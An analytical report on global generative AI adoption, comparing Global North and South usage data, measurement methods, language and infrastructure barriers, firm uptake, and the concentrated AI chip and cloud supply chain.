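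American telephones after 1894 were close to the second situation, since a farmer needed only wire and a modest income. HIV drugs were in between. The end of British controls on spinning machines in 1843 changed little for poor countries, because they lacked other things they needed. *Technology in the Great Divergence* (Clark and Feenstra 2003) shows that by the late nineteenth century poor countries could buy the same equipment as rich ones, usually from Britain. Incomes kept diverging because poor countries got less out of that equipment, even on railways that Western experts planned and supervised. In 1910 one cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China, Japan or Greece, according to *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark 1987). Clark attributes this to local culture after ruling out differences in machines, management and training. Many economists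 doubt this explanation by elimination, but the size of the gap shows that having the same machines was far from enough to make workers equally productive.

The widest gaps have also lasted longer than controls tend to. British patents usually ran for 14 years and had no force abroad, so Watt's patent did not stop a workshop in Brazil from copying his engine. Countries outside the West trailed Western ones by 42 years in adopting the technologies of 1820, and patents and export bans could explain some of that lag but not most of it. Expired patents also cannot explain why poor countries went on to use technologies less, or why many people still have no electricity.

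A delay can still do permanent damage. People died while HIV drugs cost $10,000, before the price fell, and the towns along Ghana's first railways stayed ahead long after lorries had replaced the trains. Within a rich country, a control such as a patent can also account for most of the shortfall for a decade or more, as Bell's telephone patents seem to have done.

Colonial governments may have organised more of the unevenness than patent holders did. When Britain taxed imported cloth in India at 3.5%, Manchester's manufacturers insisted on a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills, so India's mills got no protection while they learned. Independent countries could support their own industries. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how the governments of Japan, France and the United States supplied complements by smuggling in machines, hiring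 British engineers, or paying for training and railways. Colonies could not choose such policies for themselves. If that is why some of them still lacked skills and industry in 1950, then governments also organised part of the unevenness that looks like a result of poverty. The paper treats the question of how much government policy drove nineteenth-century industrialisation as still open, so the size of that part is not yet known.

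## How evenly has AI spread so far?

Generative AI runs on phones, computers and networks that many people already have, so it could spread without the track-laying or power station construction that railways and electricity required. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months people in most countries could use it. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide were using a generative AI product by the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North, a rough grouping of richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and much of Asia.

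### Global North and Global South

The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and its early 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from press coverage of a September update, which tracks 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (points) | Ratio |
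|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Over the whole period, use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Because the North started higher, these similar growth rates widened the gap by more than a quarter but barely changed the ratio. Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter report that use was growing more than twice as fast in the North. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but relative to where each group started, use grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

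The steady ratio is a weak sign that the South is climbing more slowly as well as starting later. If the South were following the same S-curve as the North a few years behind, it should now be growing noticeably faster in relative terms, because the North has less room left to grow. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the South would have risen from 13.1% to 17.0% while the North rose from 22.9% to 28.8%. It reached only 16.2%, though the shortfall is under one point and the data are rough. At the pace of the past year, the South would reach the North's early-2025 level in late 2028, about three and a half years after the North did.

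Most AI users nevertheless live in the Global South. The averages imply that only about a fifth of the world's people aged 15 to 64 live in the North, which puts more than two thirds of users in the South. An AI company can truthfully say that most of the world's users are in developing countries, even though a person in a rich country is nearly twice as likely to use AI.

Countries differ far more than the two averages do. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), and the Thai newswire อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the UAE's first-quarter figure, 70.1%. Ireland, France and Norway are just under 50%. The United States, where most of the leading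 AI companies are based, ranks 21st with 33.0%, and Thailand has 13.4%.

Use can also jump within a year. In South Korea, it rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI pictures in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli, and models that had become good at Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Use is also growing quickly in some poorer countries, though from low levels. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it rose by 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia, compared with 18% worldwide.

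### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose users agree to share diagnostic data. These records include visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn the records into a share of a country's whole working-age population:

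share using AI = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (scaling factor for phones)

For the first term, they drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because people who do most of their browsing elsewhere would make AI use look rarer than it is. For the second, they estimate the number of computers and tablets per person and convert it to a score, from 0.1 for the country with the fewest to 1 for a country near the top of the range. For the third, they take the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country and assume AI use divides in the same way. They then subtract an estimate of the people counted twice.

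Suppose that 40% of Windows users in each of three countries use AI.

| | Many computers | Few computers | Fewest in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer score | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mobile traffic relative to desktop | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI users on computers | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| AI users on phones | 40% | 16% | 8% |
| Counted twice | 16% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Estimated share using AI | 64% | 22.7% | 11.7% |

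Windows users are equally keen on AI in all three countries, but the estimates of AI use range from 12% to 64%, mainly because some countries have more computers than others. Misra and colleagues report a close link between AI use and income per head, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that link comes from the method, since rich countries have more computers. But the method also overstates AI use in the poorest countries, because a country with almost no computers still gets a score of 0.1.

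The method is least reliable for phone use. Microsoft's records come mainly from computers, while in much of Africa and South Asia most people go online only by phone. If those people use chatbots less than they use the rest of the web, the estimate for their country is too high. If they use AI mainly inside apps such as WhatsApp, it is probably too low.

Misra and colleagues also adjust for people who refuse to share data. In countries where fewer people than average agree to share, they blend the country's own figure with the world average. If the sharing rate is half the average, the two figures count equally. This keeps small samples from producing extreme results, but it also pulls countries that really are unusual towards the world average. Sharing rates are especially low in parts of Europe.

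Surveys give different results from Microsoft's figures. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reports that 48% of Danes and 23% of Bulgarians aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's figures for the second half of that year show a much smaller gap, with 28.7% for Denmark and 27.3% for Bulgaria. In the United States, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of people aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, nearly twice Microsoft's 28.3%. The country's ranking of 21st may therefore reflect Microsoft's method as much as Americans' actual use of AI.

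### One billion users or three billion?

Microsoft's 18.8% is about 1 billion of the world's roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. The World Bank says more than 3 billion people use generative AI every month. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

Some of the difference comes from what each organisation counts. Microsoft leaves out children under 15 and people over 64. Companies count accounts or devices, so someone who uses ChatGPT at work and at home may be counted twice, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears in both companies' totals. Microsoft's own figures also vary with the period they cover. Its *AI Diffusion Report* says that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in under three years, which includes everyone who had ever tried them, while its estimate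 for the second half of 2025 implies about 860 million users in that half-year.

Microsoft may have undercounted users in China. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia and Iran and partly for China. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official source of the country's internet statistics, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, while Microsoft's estimate for that half-year implies about 555 million in the entire Global South. Both figures are unlikely to be right, even though the Chinese count includes children and probably some people who use AI very little. If Microsoft has missed a few hundred million Chinese users, the true ratio between North and South is smaller than 1.8. But the American and Danish surveys suggest that it has missed users in the North as well, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

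OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so ChatGPT's users and China's AI users barely overlap. Together they come to about 1.7 billion, but that figure includes duplicate accounts and leaves out people who use only other services. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is 1.5 to 2 billion people, or a quarter to a third of everyone online. The World Bank's figure of 3 billion would be almost half of everyone online. It is plausible only if it includes people who see AI without choosing to, such as the 2 billion a month who, according to Google, were already seeing AI summaries above their search results in mid-2025. People who read these summaries have used generative AI in a sense, but not to write, study or work.

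### The poorest countries

An average for the Global South mostly reflects large countries such as China, Brazil and India, because countries like Malawi and Niger have too few people to affect it much. World Bank researchers separated countries by income group and found that in April 2025 about a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income countries, a ratio of about 36 to 1.

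That comparison covers only people who are online. Only about 27% of people in low-income countries were online at the time, so ChatGPT users made up roughly 0.2% of the population there, against about 23% in high-income countries, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Low-income countries, with some 650 million people, therefore had little more than a million ChatGPT users in total.

These figures have faults too. As Misra and colleagues point out, the World Bank relied on the firm Semrush's estimates of website traffic, which miss people who use an app. The figures also leave out chatbots other than ChatGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models for anyone to download and offers a free chatbot, and Microsoft estimates that Africans use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Even if ten times as many people in low-income countries used some other chatbot as used ChatGPT,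 chatbot users would still be under 8% of those online.

Microsoft has little data on these countries. Misra and colleagues combined Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda into one East African region because each had too little traffic for a separate estimate. The World Bank's figure is probably more accurate for the poorest countries, and Microsoft's is probably more accurate for large middle-income countries other than China.

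The gap in ChatGPT use is closing in relative terms. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI and academic economists, reported that by May 2025 the number of users was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Fast growth is easy from almost nothing, but a country stuck at a very low ceiling would soon stop growing faster than the leader. The late follower in the earlier example of two countries on one curve also grew faster than the leader.

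### How much people use it

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes an index that comes closer to measuring intensity of use than a count of users does. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the country uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) calculated it from a million conversations for *The Anthropic Economic Index report*.

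| Country | Index |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

On average, a working-age person in Singapore uses Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Microsoft's estimates rarely differ that much between countries. One reason is that the index reflects both how many people use Claude and how often they use it. Another is that Claude is unusually popular with programmers. Coding made up 36% of conversations worldwide and more than half in India, so a country with few programmers could score low on Claude and still use ChatGPT heavily. The index uses data from August 2025 and does not cover China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

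The type of use varies too. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with a low index used Claude for a narrower range of tasks. They were also more likely to hand over a whole task than to work through it with Claude, even after allowing for differences in the tasks. People in countries with a high index used Claude more for education, science and business. Early users of a technology are often specialists, and the range of uses grows as more people join them, so the narrow pattern may fade.

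### Age, education, sex and size of firm

AI use can vary as much within a country as between countries. Eurostat found that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, compared with 33% of everyone aged 16 to 74. Among American adults, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 58% of those under 30 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those over 64. About half of Americans with a university degree had tried it, compared with 18% of those with a high school education or less. However, in most of the European countries Watanabe studied, education made less difference to AI use than it had made to internet use at a similar stage.

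The gap between men and women has narrowed fastest. *How People Use ChatGPT* estimates that the share of active users with typically male first names fell from about 80% in the months after ChatGPT's launch to 48% by June 2025. Names are an imperfect guide to gender, and the figures combine all countries. Fewer women than men use mobile internet in low- and middle-income countries, so few women may use AI in some countries even if the worldwide total is balanced.

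AI use also varies by place within the United States. Appel and colleagues found that people in Washington, DC used Claude 3.82 times as much as expected for the city's population, a ratio slightly higher than Utah's and much higher than most states'.

AI use among firms varies widely by size and country. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, reported in January 2026 that 20% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from 9% two years earlier. The share was 52% for large firms and 17% for small ones. AI subscriptions are cheap, so price probably doesn't explain why small firms are so far behind. By Eurostat's count, 42% of Danish firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5% of Romanian ones.

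Comparable figures for poorer countries are scarce. Brazil's statistics office found that the share of industrial firms with at least 100 employees using AI rose from 17% in 2022 to 42% in 2024, not far below the share among large firms in the OECD. But most Brazilian workers have much smaller employers or work for themselves. Surveys of AI use also count a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around one. The World Bank's technology surveys of firms are better at measuring this difference. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also distinguishes between having access to AI and being able to use it to raise productivity.

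### Faster than the computer and the internet

In the United States, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Bick and his colleagues compared them about three years after each became widely available.

| Technology | Starting point | Share of Americans using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
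| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 55% |

The starting points favour AI a little. Researchers had used the internet for many years before 1995, while generative AI had far fewer users before ChatGPT. The bigger difference is what adoption required. IBM's first PC cost at least $1,565, while trying ChatGPT took a web browser and a few minutes. AI could use the wires, phones and habits that people already had from earlier technologies.

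AI started at a much higher level of adoption than older technologies, but its growth since then has been less unusual. If adoption eventually reaches 100%, Microsoft's data imply a speed of about 0.27 in the Global North over the past year, close to the 0.24 of Watt's steam engine in British counties. At 0.27, going from 10% to 90% takes 16 years. The American survey implies a speed of 0.40, or 11 years. If the ceiling is below 100%, the true speed is higher and growth will stop sooner.

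AI use in some high-income countries has risen past the ceiling that Misra and colleagues thought they saw in 2025. At that time, most high-income countries clustered between 25% and 45%, and use seemed to level off as income rose. Since then, Ireland, France and Norway have risen close to 50%, and the UAE, which was already an exception, has gone from 59% to 73%.

AI has also spread more evenly than the internet had when it reached a similar share of the world. According to the ITU, 16% of the world's people were online in 2005, when 51% of people in developed countries and 8% in developing countries used the internet. That was a gap of 43 percentage points and a ratio of more than 6 to 1. Microsoft's latest figures for AI show a gap of 12.6 points and a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The groupings differ slightly and Microsoft's method has the faults described above, but these are too small to explain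 the difference.

The order in which people adopt AI has not changed. Rich countries lead poor ones, graduates lead people with less schooling, and large firms lead small ones. The ratio of adoption between North and South has held steady for a year, though it should have shrunk if the South were simply adopting later. The differences are widest on the measure closest to intensity of use, which is also where poor countries fell behind with telephones, cars and electricity.

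Part of the gap in AI use comes from the older gap in internet use. Microsoft estimates that 90.1% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 65.7% in the Global South, a ratio of 1.37. Among people who are online, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, a ratio of 1.30. Multiplying these ratios gives the overall ratio in AI use, 1.79. If everyone in the South were online and the newly connected used AI at the same rate as those already online there, the gap would shrink by about two-thirds, from 12.1 percentage points to about 4.

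## What stops people from using AI where it is on offer?

A shopkeeper in rural Nigeria who wants a chatbot to write an advert needs electricity, an internet connection, a phone that can go online and money for data. The chatbot has to work in her language, she has to be able to judge its answer, and the advert has to suit her customers. If 80% of people met each of these seven requirements, and meeting one made no difference to the chance of meeting another, only 21% would meet all seven. Removing one requirement would raise that to 26%. In practice the same people tend to fail several requirements at once, so more than 21% would meet all seven, but removing one would help even fewer of the rest.

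### Power, connection and device

Part of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South comes from the older gap in internet use. Microsoft's figures for early 2026 show how much of this share could be due to a lack of electricity.

| | Global North | Global South | Ratio at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.24 |
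| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.30 |

(The second ratio compares people who have electricity, and the third compares people who are online.)

Lack of electricity contributes least, and the largest drop comes among people who are online. These ratios ignore people who charge a phone at a neighbour's house, and a connection that fails every afternoon is counted as a full connection.

Unreliable service also lowers use among people who count as connected. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet, according to the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In Thailand, Google Health tested a tool that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics, so nurses could screen fewer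 patients.

The effect of devices is harder to isolate. Microsoft's estimates can't measure it, because they assume low AI use wherever computers are scarce. The best evidence comes from GSMA's surveys of mobile internet use, which find that people most often drop out after hearing about it but before owning a phone that can use it. Some AI services answer voice calls or text messages from basic phones, which are much more common than smartphones in low-income countries.

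### Price

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so subscription prices affect how much people use AI more than whether they use it at all. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, about a fifth or more of average income in a low-income country. Few people there can pay that, and the rest are left with weaker models or tighter limits.

People who use AI for free still pay for data, but a chatbot can be cheaper to use than a web search. Teachers in Sierra Leone preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to web search, partly because its answers used less data, according to the World Bank. A chatbot sends a few lines of text, while a search leads to pages full of images and adverts.

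### Why models are better at some languages

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection, so it does best in the languages most common in that collection. Much of the text comes from the web. In February 2026, English accounted for 43% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use heavily, although only about 5% of the world's people speak English as a first language. Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French each accounted for between 4.5% and 6.2%.

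How well AI models handle a language depends more on how much digital text it has than on how many people speak it. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish have few speakers but plenty of text, while Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria but very little text. The World Bank cites tests in which models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. Dialects cause errors even in languages with plenty of text. When researchers replaced one key word in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%.

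In a World Bank survey, more than three quarters of the governments that replied from low- and lower-middle-income countries named weak AI support for local languages as an important barrier.

### A ranking of 6,003 languages

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) ranked 6,003 languages by how many AI models and datasets exist for each. They used archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, from each December between 2020 and 2025.

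The number of models falls with rank roughly as

x(k) = C / k^α

where x(k) is the number of models for the language at rank k, C is a constant and α sets how steep the fall is. Among the top languages α is 0.89, so a language twice as far down the list has about 54% as many models. From about rank 116, near Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, α rises to 1.69, and doubling the rank leaves only 31%. Most languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies, with schools and publishers that produce text. English sits far above the curve and gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom gained about four.

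A language with ten times as many speakers as another tends to have only about twice as many models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Occhini and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.910, where 0 means every language has the same number of models and 1 means a single language has them all. The coefficient rose to 0.966 when they excluded models that cover several languages.

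Their second curve counts the people whose language has at least one ready-to-use conversational model. They fitted an S-shaped formula to the years 2020 to 2024 and found that coverage rose almost at once, without the slow start of mobile phones or personal computers. By the middle of the period it had reached about 40% of its estimated ceiling. One release can add hundreds of languages in a day, which no phone company could do. But the curve counts a language as covered even if its only model is poor, so it is a very weak measure of access.

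Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening exponentially. That fairly describes the number of models, but it probably overstates the gap that users experience. The ten-thousandth English model adds almost nothing for an English speaker. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which most people use, aren't on Hugging Face for anyone to download, and each works in dozens of languages. An Igbo speaker needs one good model that handles Igbo well, and a count of models doesn't show whether one exists.

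### The same sentence can cost more

Language models first split text into fragments called tokens, using a list of common fragments compiled from sample text. Where English dominates the sample, common English words become single tokens, while a word in Hindi or Amharic may break into many small pieces. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

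AI companies charge developers by the token, so a developer who builds a farming adviser in a language that needs three times as many tokens as English pays about three times as much to give the same advice. Extra tokens also slow the answer down and fill the model's working memory sooner, so it can take in less of a long document.

This penalty has shrunk. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published an example sentence that had previously taken 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi. With a new list of fragments, the sentence took 24 tokens in English and 31 in Hindi, so the Hindi version went from 3.3 times as many tokens as the English to 1.3 times. The reduction came from redesigning the list, which is much cheaper than collecting a new library of Hindi text.

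### How much language lowers use

Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language from that of poverty in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*. In 2025 about 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language had little digital text, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. When the researchers compared countries with similar incomes, electricity, internet access and age structure, the difference attributable to language was 2.1 percentage points. That is less than a fifth of the raw 11.4-point gap, but equal to about a fifth of AI use in the low-text countries.

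The margin of error is wide, from 0.4 to 3.8 points. The sorting also gives each country a single language, so Chad and Cameroon count as well supplied with digital text because French is an official language, although many people there speak something else at home. That would make the effect look smaller than it is. But the comparison doesn't account for schooling, and countries with little digital text may also have weaker schools, which would make the effect look larger. Misra and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap narrowed or widened between 2024 and 2025.

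Language seems to affect firms too. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that firms based in English-speaking countries were 12% more likely to adopt AI tools. The difference was no smaller among firms that already used other software in English, so an inability to read English can't fully explain it.

AI use in Japan has grown as models have become better at Japanese. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. Microsoft reports that the share of Japanese people using AI rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 20% across the Global North.

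The timing supports Microsoft's view that AI models' better Japanese drove the rise. But Japan also introduced new national policies in those months, and Microsoft has no comparison group that had the policies without the language improvement. Japan also started from a low level of use for a rich country, which makes fast growth easier.

### What early users did with AI

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, by Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and Isaac Slaughter of the University of Washington, covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. The sample includes up to 250 users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user, and leaves out anyone with fewer than five.

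For each conversation, an AI model summarised what else the user had asked about, then sorted the conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. Two researchers labelled a small sample by hand as a check. The model's labels matched one researcher's 74% of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers' labels matched each other.

In two thirds of the countries, schooling was the main use for most of the sampled users. Its share tended to be higher in poorer countries, with a rank correlation with income of −0.64 (−1 would mean the share always fell as income rose). Paid work was also more common in poorer countries, though less strongly so (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). Daepp and Slaughter point out that research on the early internet found nearly the opposite, with disadvantaged users spending more of their time on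 entertainment.

Poorer countries do not necessarily make better use of AI. Students there may have been the first to try it, and workers in rich countries may have been paying for other chatbots by 2024. Anthropic's index of Claude use shows a different pattern, with more educational use in the countries that use Claude most. The two services attract different people, so neither is a good guide to how a whole country uses AI.

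The study has more direct evidence on language. In Asia and Africa, the share of sampled users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the share of the population thought to know it. Few people wrote in languages in which models averaged below about 65% on a standard test. Even Arabic was used less than a hundredth as much as English, and African languages, in which models averaged 41%, barely appeared. Some people can switch to English, but those who don't know it may have given up before their fifth conversation, and the study leaves out anyone who did.

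### Skill and local fit

Asking a chatbot a question, by typing or speaking, takes less skill than using a spreadsheet or comparing search results. But judging the answer can take more skill, because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Microsoft puts the share of people with basic digital skills at 70% in the Global North and 48% in the Global South. Many people also lack the reading skills that digital skills depend on. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, according to the World Bank. Voice can help people who can't read well to ask a question, but not to check the reply against a written source.

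The World Bank describes a medical AI tool that recommended too many laboratory tests after learning from rich-country data, which suggests that the fault lies in the training. A trial in Nigeria tested both whether AI's advice suited local conditions and whether its users could judge it, and its results were more mixed. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, gave an AI adviser to 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, in the north of the country. The researchers had already piloted the tool at length, partly to stop it from relying on excessive testing.

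A health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a plan, then read the AI's comments and wrote a second version. A doctor examined and treated the same patient separately, and later judged the two plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested suitable patients for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. The trial covered 660 patients between January and May 2025, but because of a labelling error, the doctors' judgements were usable for only 491.

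After reading the comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The AI led them to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine and anaemia tests that were negative. They found no more cases of the three conditions than before. The doctors saw little or no improvement in the plans, though academic doctors who only read the notes rated the AI-assisted versions higher.

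The extra tests look like the practice of a health system where tests are cheap and routine, but Abaluck and colleagues don't trace them to the training data. The AI also had only the health worker's notes, with no information about which illnesses were going round Kano that month. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers and the doctors. Stronger models have come out since early 2025 and may do better, but they would still lack any information the health worker forgot to ask for.

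The health workers in Kano followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. Yet they overwhelmingly said the advice was helpful. Poor fit therefore doesn't always reduce use. In the Thai eye clinics, the lighting was unlike that in the training photographs, and the tool rejected more than 20% of the nurses' pictures. The poor fit was obvious, so the nurses worked around the tool. In Kano, the advice was fluent and plausible, and the health workers had little reason to stop asking for it.

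### Why firms hold back

In World Bank surveys, firms that don't use AI most often say that they lack knowledge of it or that it costs too much. These reasons may overlap, since a manager who has never tried a tool can't know whether it is worth the price. Besides paying for a tool, firms have to choose it, train staff and change how they work, as they did with networked computers.

Much of the effort of adopting AI is the same for a small firm as for a large one, which helps explain why large firms in OECD countries are about three times as likely as small ones to use it. Suppose a manager needs 40 hours to choose and set up a tool that then saves each employee an hour a week. A firm with five employees recovers those hours in eight weeks, and a firm with 200 recovers them in about a day. Large firms also get more outside help, because the main AI companies now send engineers to work in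 big customers' offices.

The pattern is similar across countries. In an October 2026 article, the World Bank reported that 23% of formal firms in India used AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap was larger for advanced uses. Some firms in poorer countries have good reason to wait, and AI products designed to save expensive labour will sell slowly where labour is cheap. In much of the world, for example, the cameras, sensors and software for a shop without cashiers cost more than a cashier's wages.

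People in organisations may also hesitate to use AI because nobody knows who would answer for a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that unclear responsibility keeps organisations from building AI into their core work, and that purchases stall when developers, users and regulators mean different things by the same terms. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report by Kapur and Rosenberg for the American think tank New America, uses interviews, surveys and case studies to examine what helps and what blocks adoption in the Global South. It describes AI arriving amid scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions. Kapur and Rosenberg argue that the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it matters more than further advances at the frontier, and that closing it depends on fitting AI into existing routines and social structures. Interviews and case studies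 are good at finding such obstacles, but they can't show how much each one lowers use.

In Kenya's courts, AI did fit an existing routine. Staff used to look for mediators by phone and keep records in spreadsheets, and could take up to ten days to find someone for a new case. Now an algorithm immediately suggests a mediator based on accreditation, availability and past results, and staff assign most cases within a day. The algorithm could draw on a digital system the courts already had for managing mediation. Even so, a court assistant told the World Bank that winning over the mediators was a matter of changing the culture.

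### Which barriers are falling by themselves?

Barriers tend to fall without public help when a company can make money by lowering them. Japan is a rich market of more than 120 million people, so AI companies had a strong reason to make their products work better in Japanese. They would earn much less from doing the same for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language near the bottom of Occhini and colleagues' ranking. Large languages such as Hindi and Swahili are probably catching up, but the Microsoft comparison of 2024 and 2025 shows no sign yet of countries with little digital text catching up as a group.

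AI answers of a given quality are quickly getting cheaper because AI companies compete and models are becoming more efficient. But phones are getting more expensive, partly because AI data centres are buying up memory chips.

Some people can't use AI because they lack reliable electricity, and power companies can have a reason not to supply it. In many developing countries, these companies must sell to rural households below cost, and governments are slow to repay the difference. Every extra unit they supply loses them money, so they provide power to villages for only some hours of the day. Mobile operators have a similar but weaker reason not to cover the last places without a signal, where few people live and most are poor.

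Workers build skills and organisations change how they work mainly through experience. Firms and workers can start gaining that experience sooner with AI than factories could with electric motors, because they don't need a new building to try a chatbot. But changing how a hospital or tax office works still takes years, and an organisation that clears one obstacle often meets another. In the Thai clinics, nurses who had an AI tool to screen for eye disease also needed better lighting and a faster internet connection.

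## Who controls the supply of AI, and how do they limit it?

A clinic can have reliable power, fast internet and trained nurses and still depend on distant companies and governments for AI. The World Bank gives the example of a farmer in Brazil who sends a chatbot a photo of a diseased maize plant. The app passes the photo to an AI model running on specialised chips, perhaps in a data centre abroad. An American company probably designed those chips, and a Taiwanese factory made them with Dutch machines. At each step, somebody could refuse to sell, limit supply or charge more.

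| Step | Main suppliers | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker of the machines that the most advanced chips need |
| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan) | Makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia's chips provide roughly 60% of the world's AI computing power |
| Data centres and cloud services | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Together own 71% of AI computing power |
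| Models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | At least 94 companies built large models between 2018 and 2024 |
| Apps | Chatbots, messaging services, thousands of small developers | Many apps, but a few companies run the app stores and messaging services |

### Chips and data centres

ASML sold 44 of its most advanced chipmaking machines in 2024, for at least about $220 million each, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. China has some power over raw materials because it produces 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in high-performance chips. In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States, then suspended the ban in November 2025.

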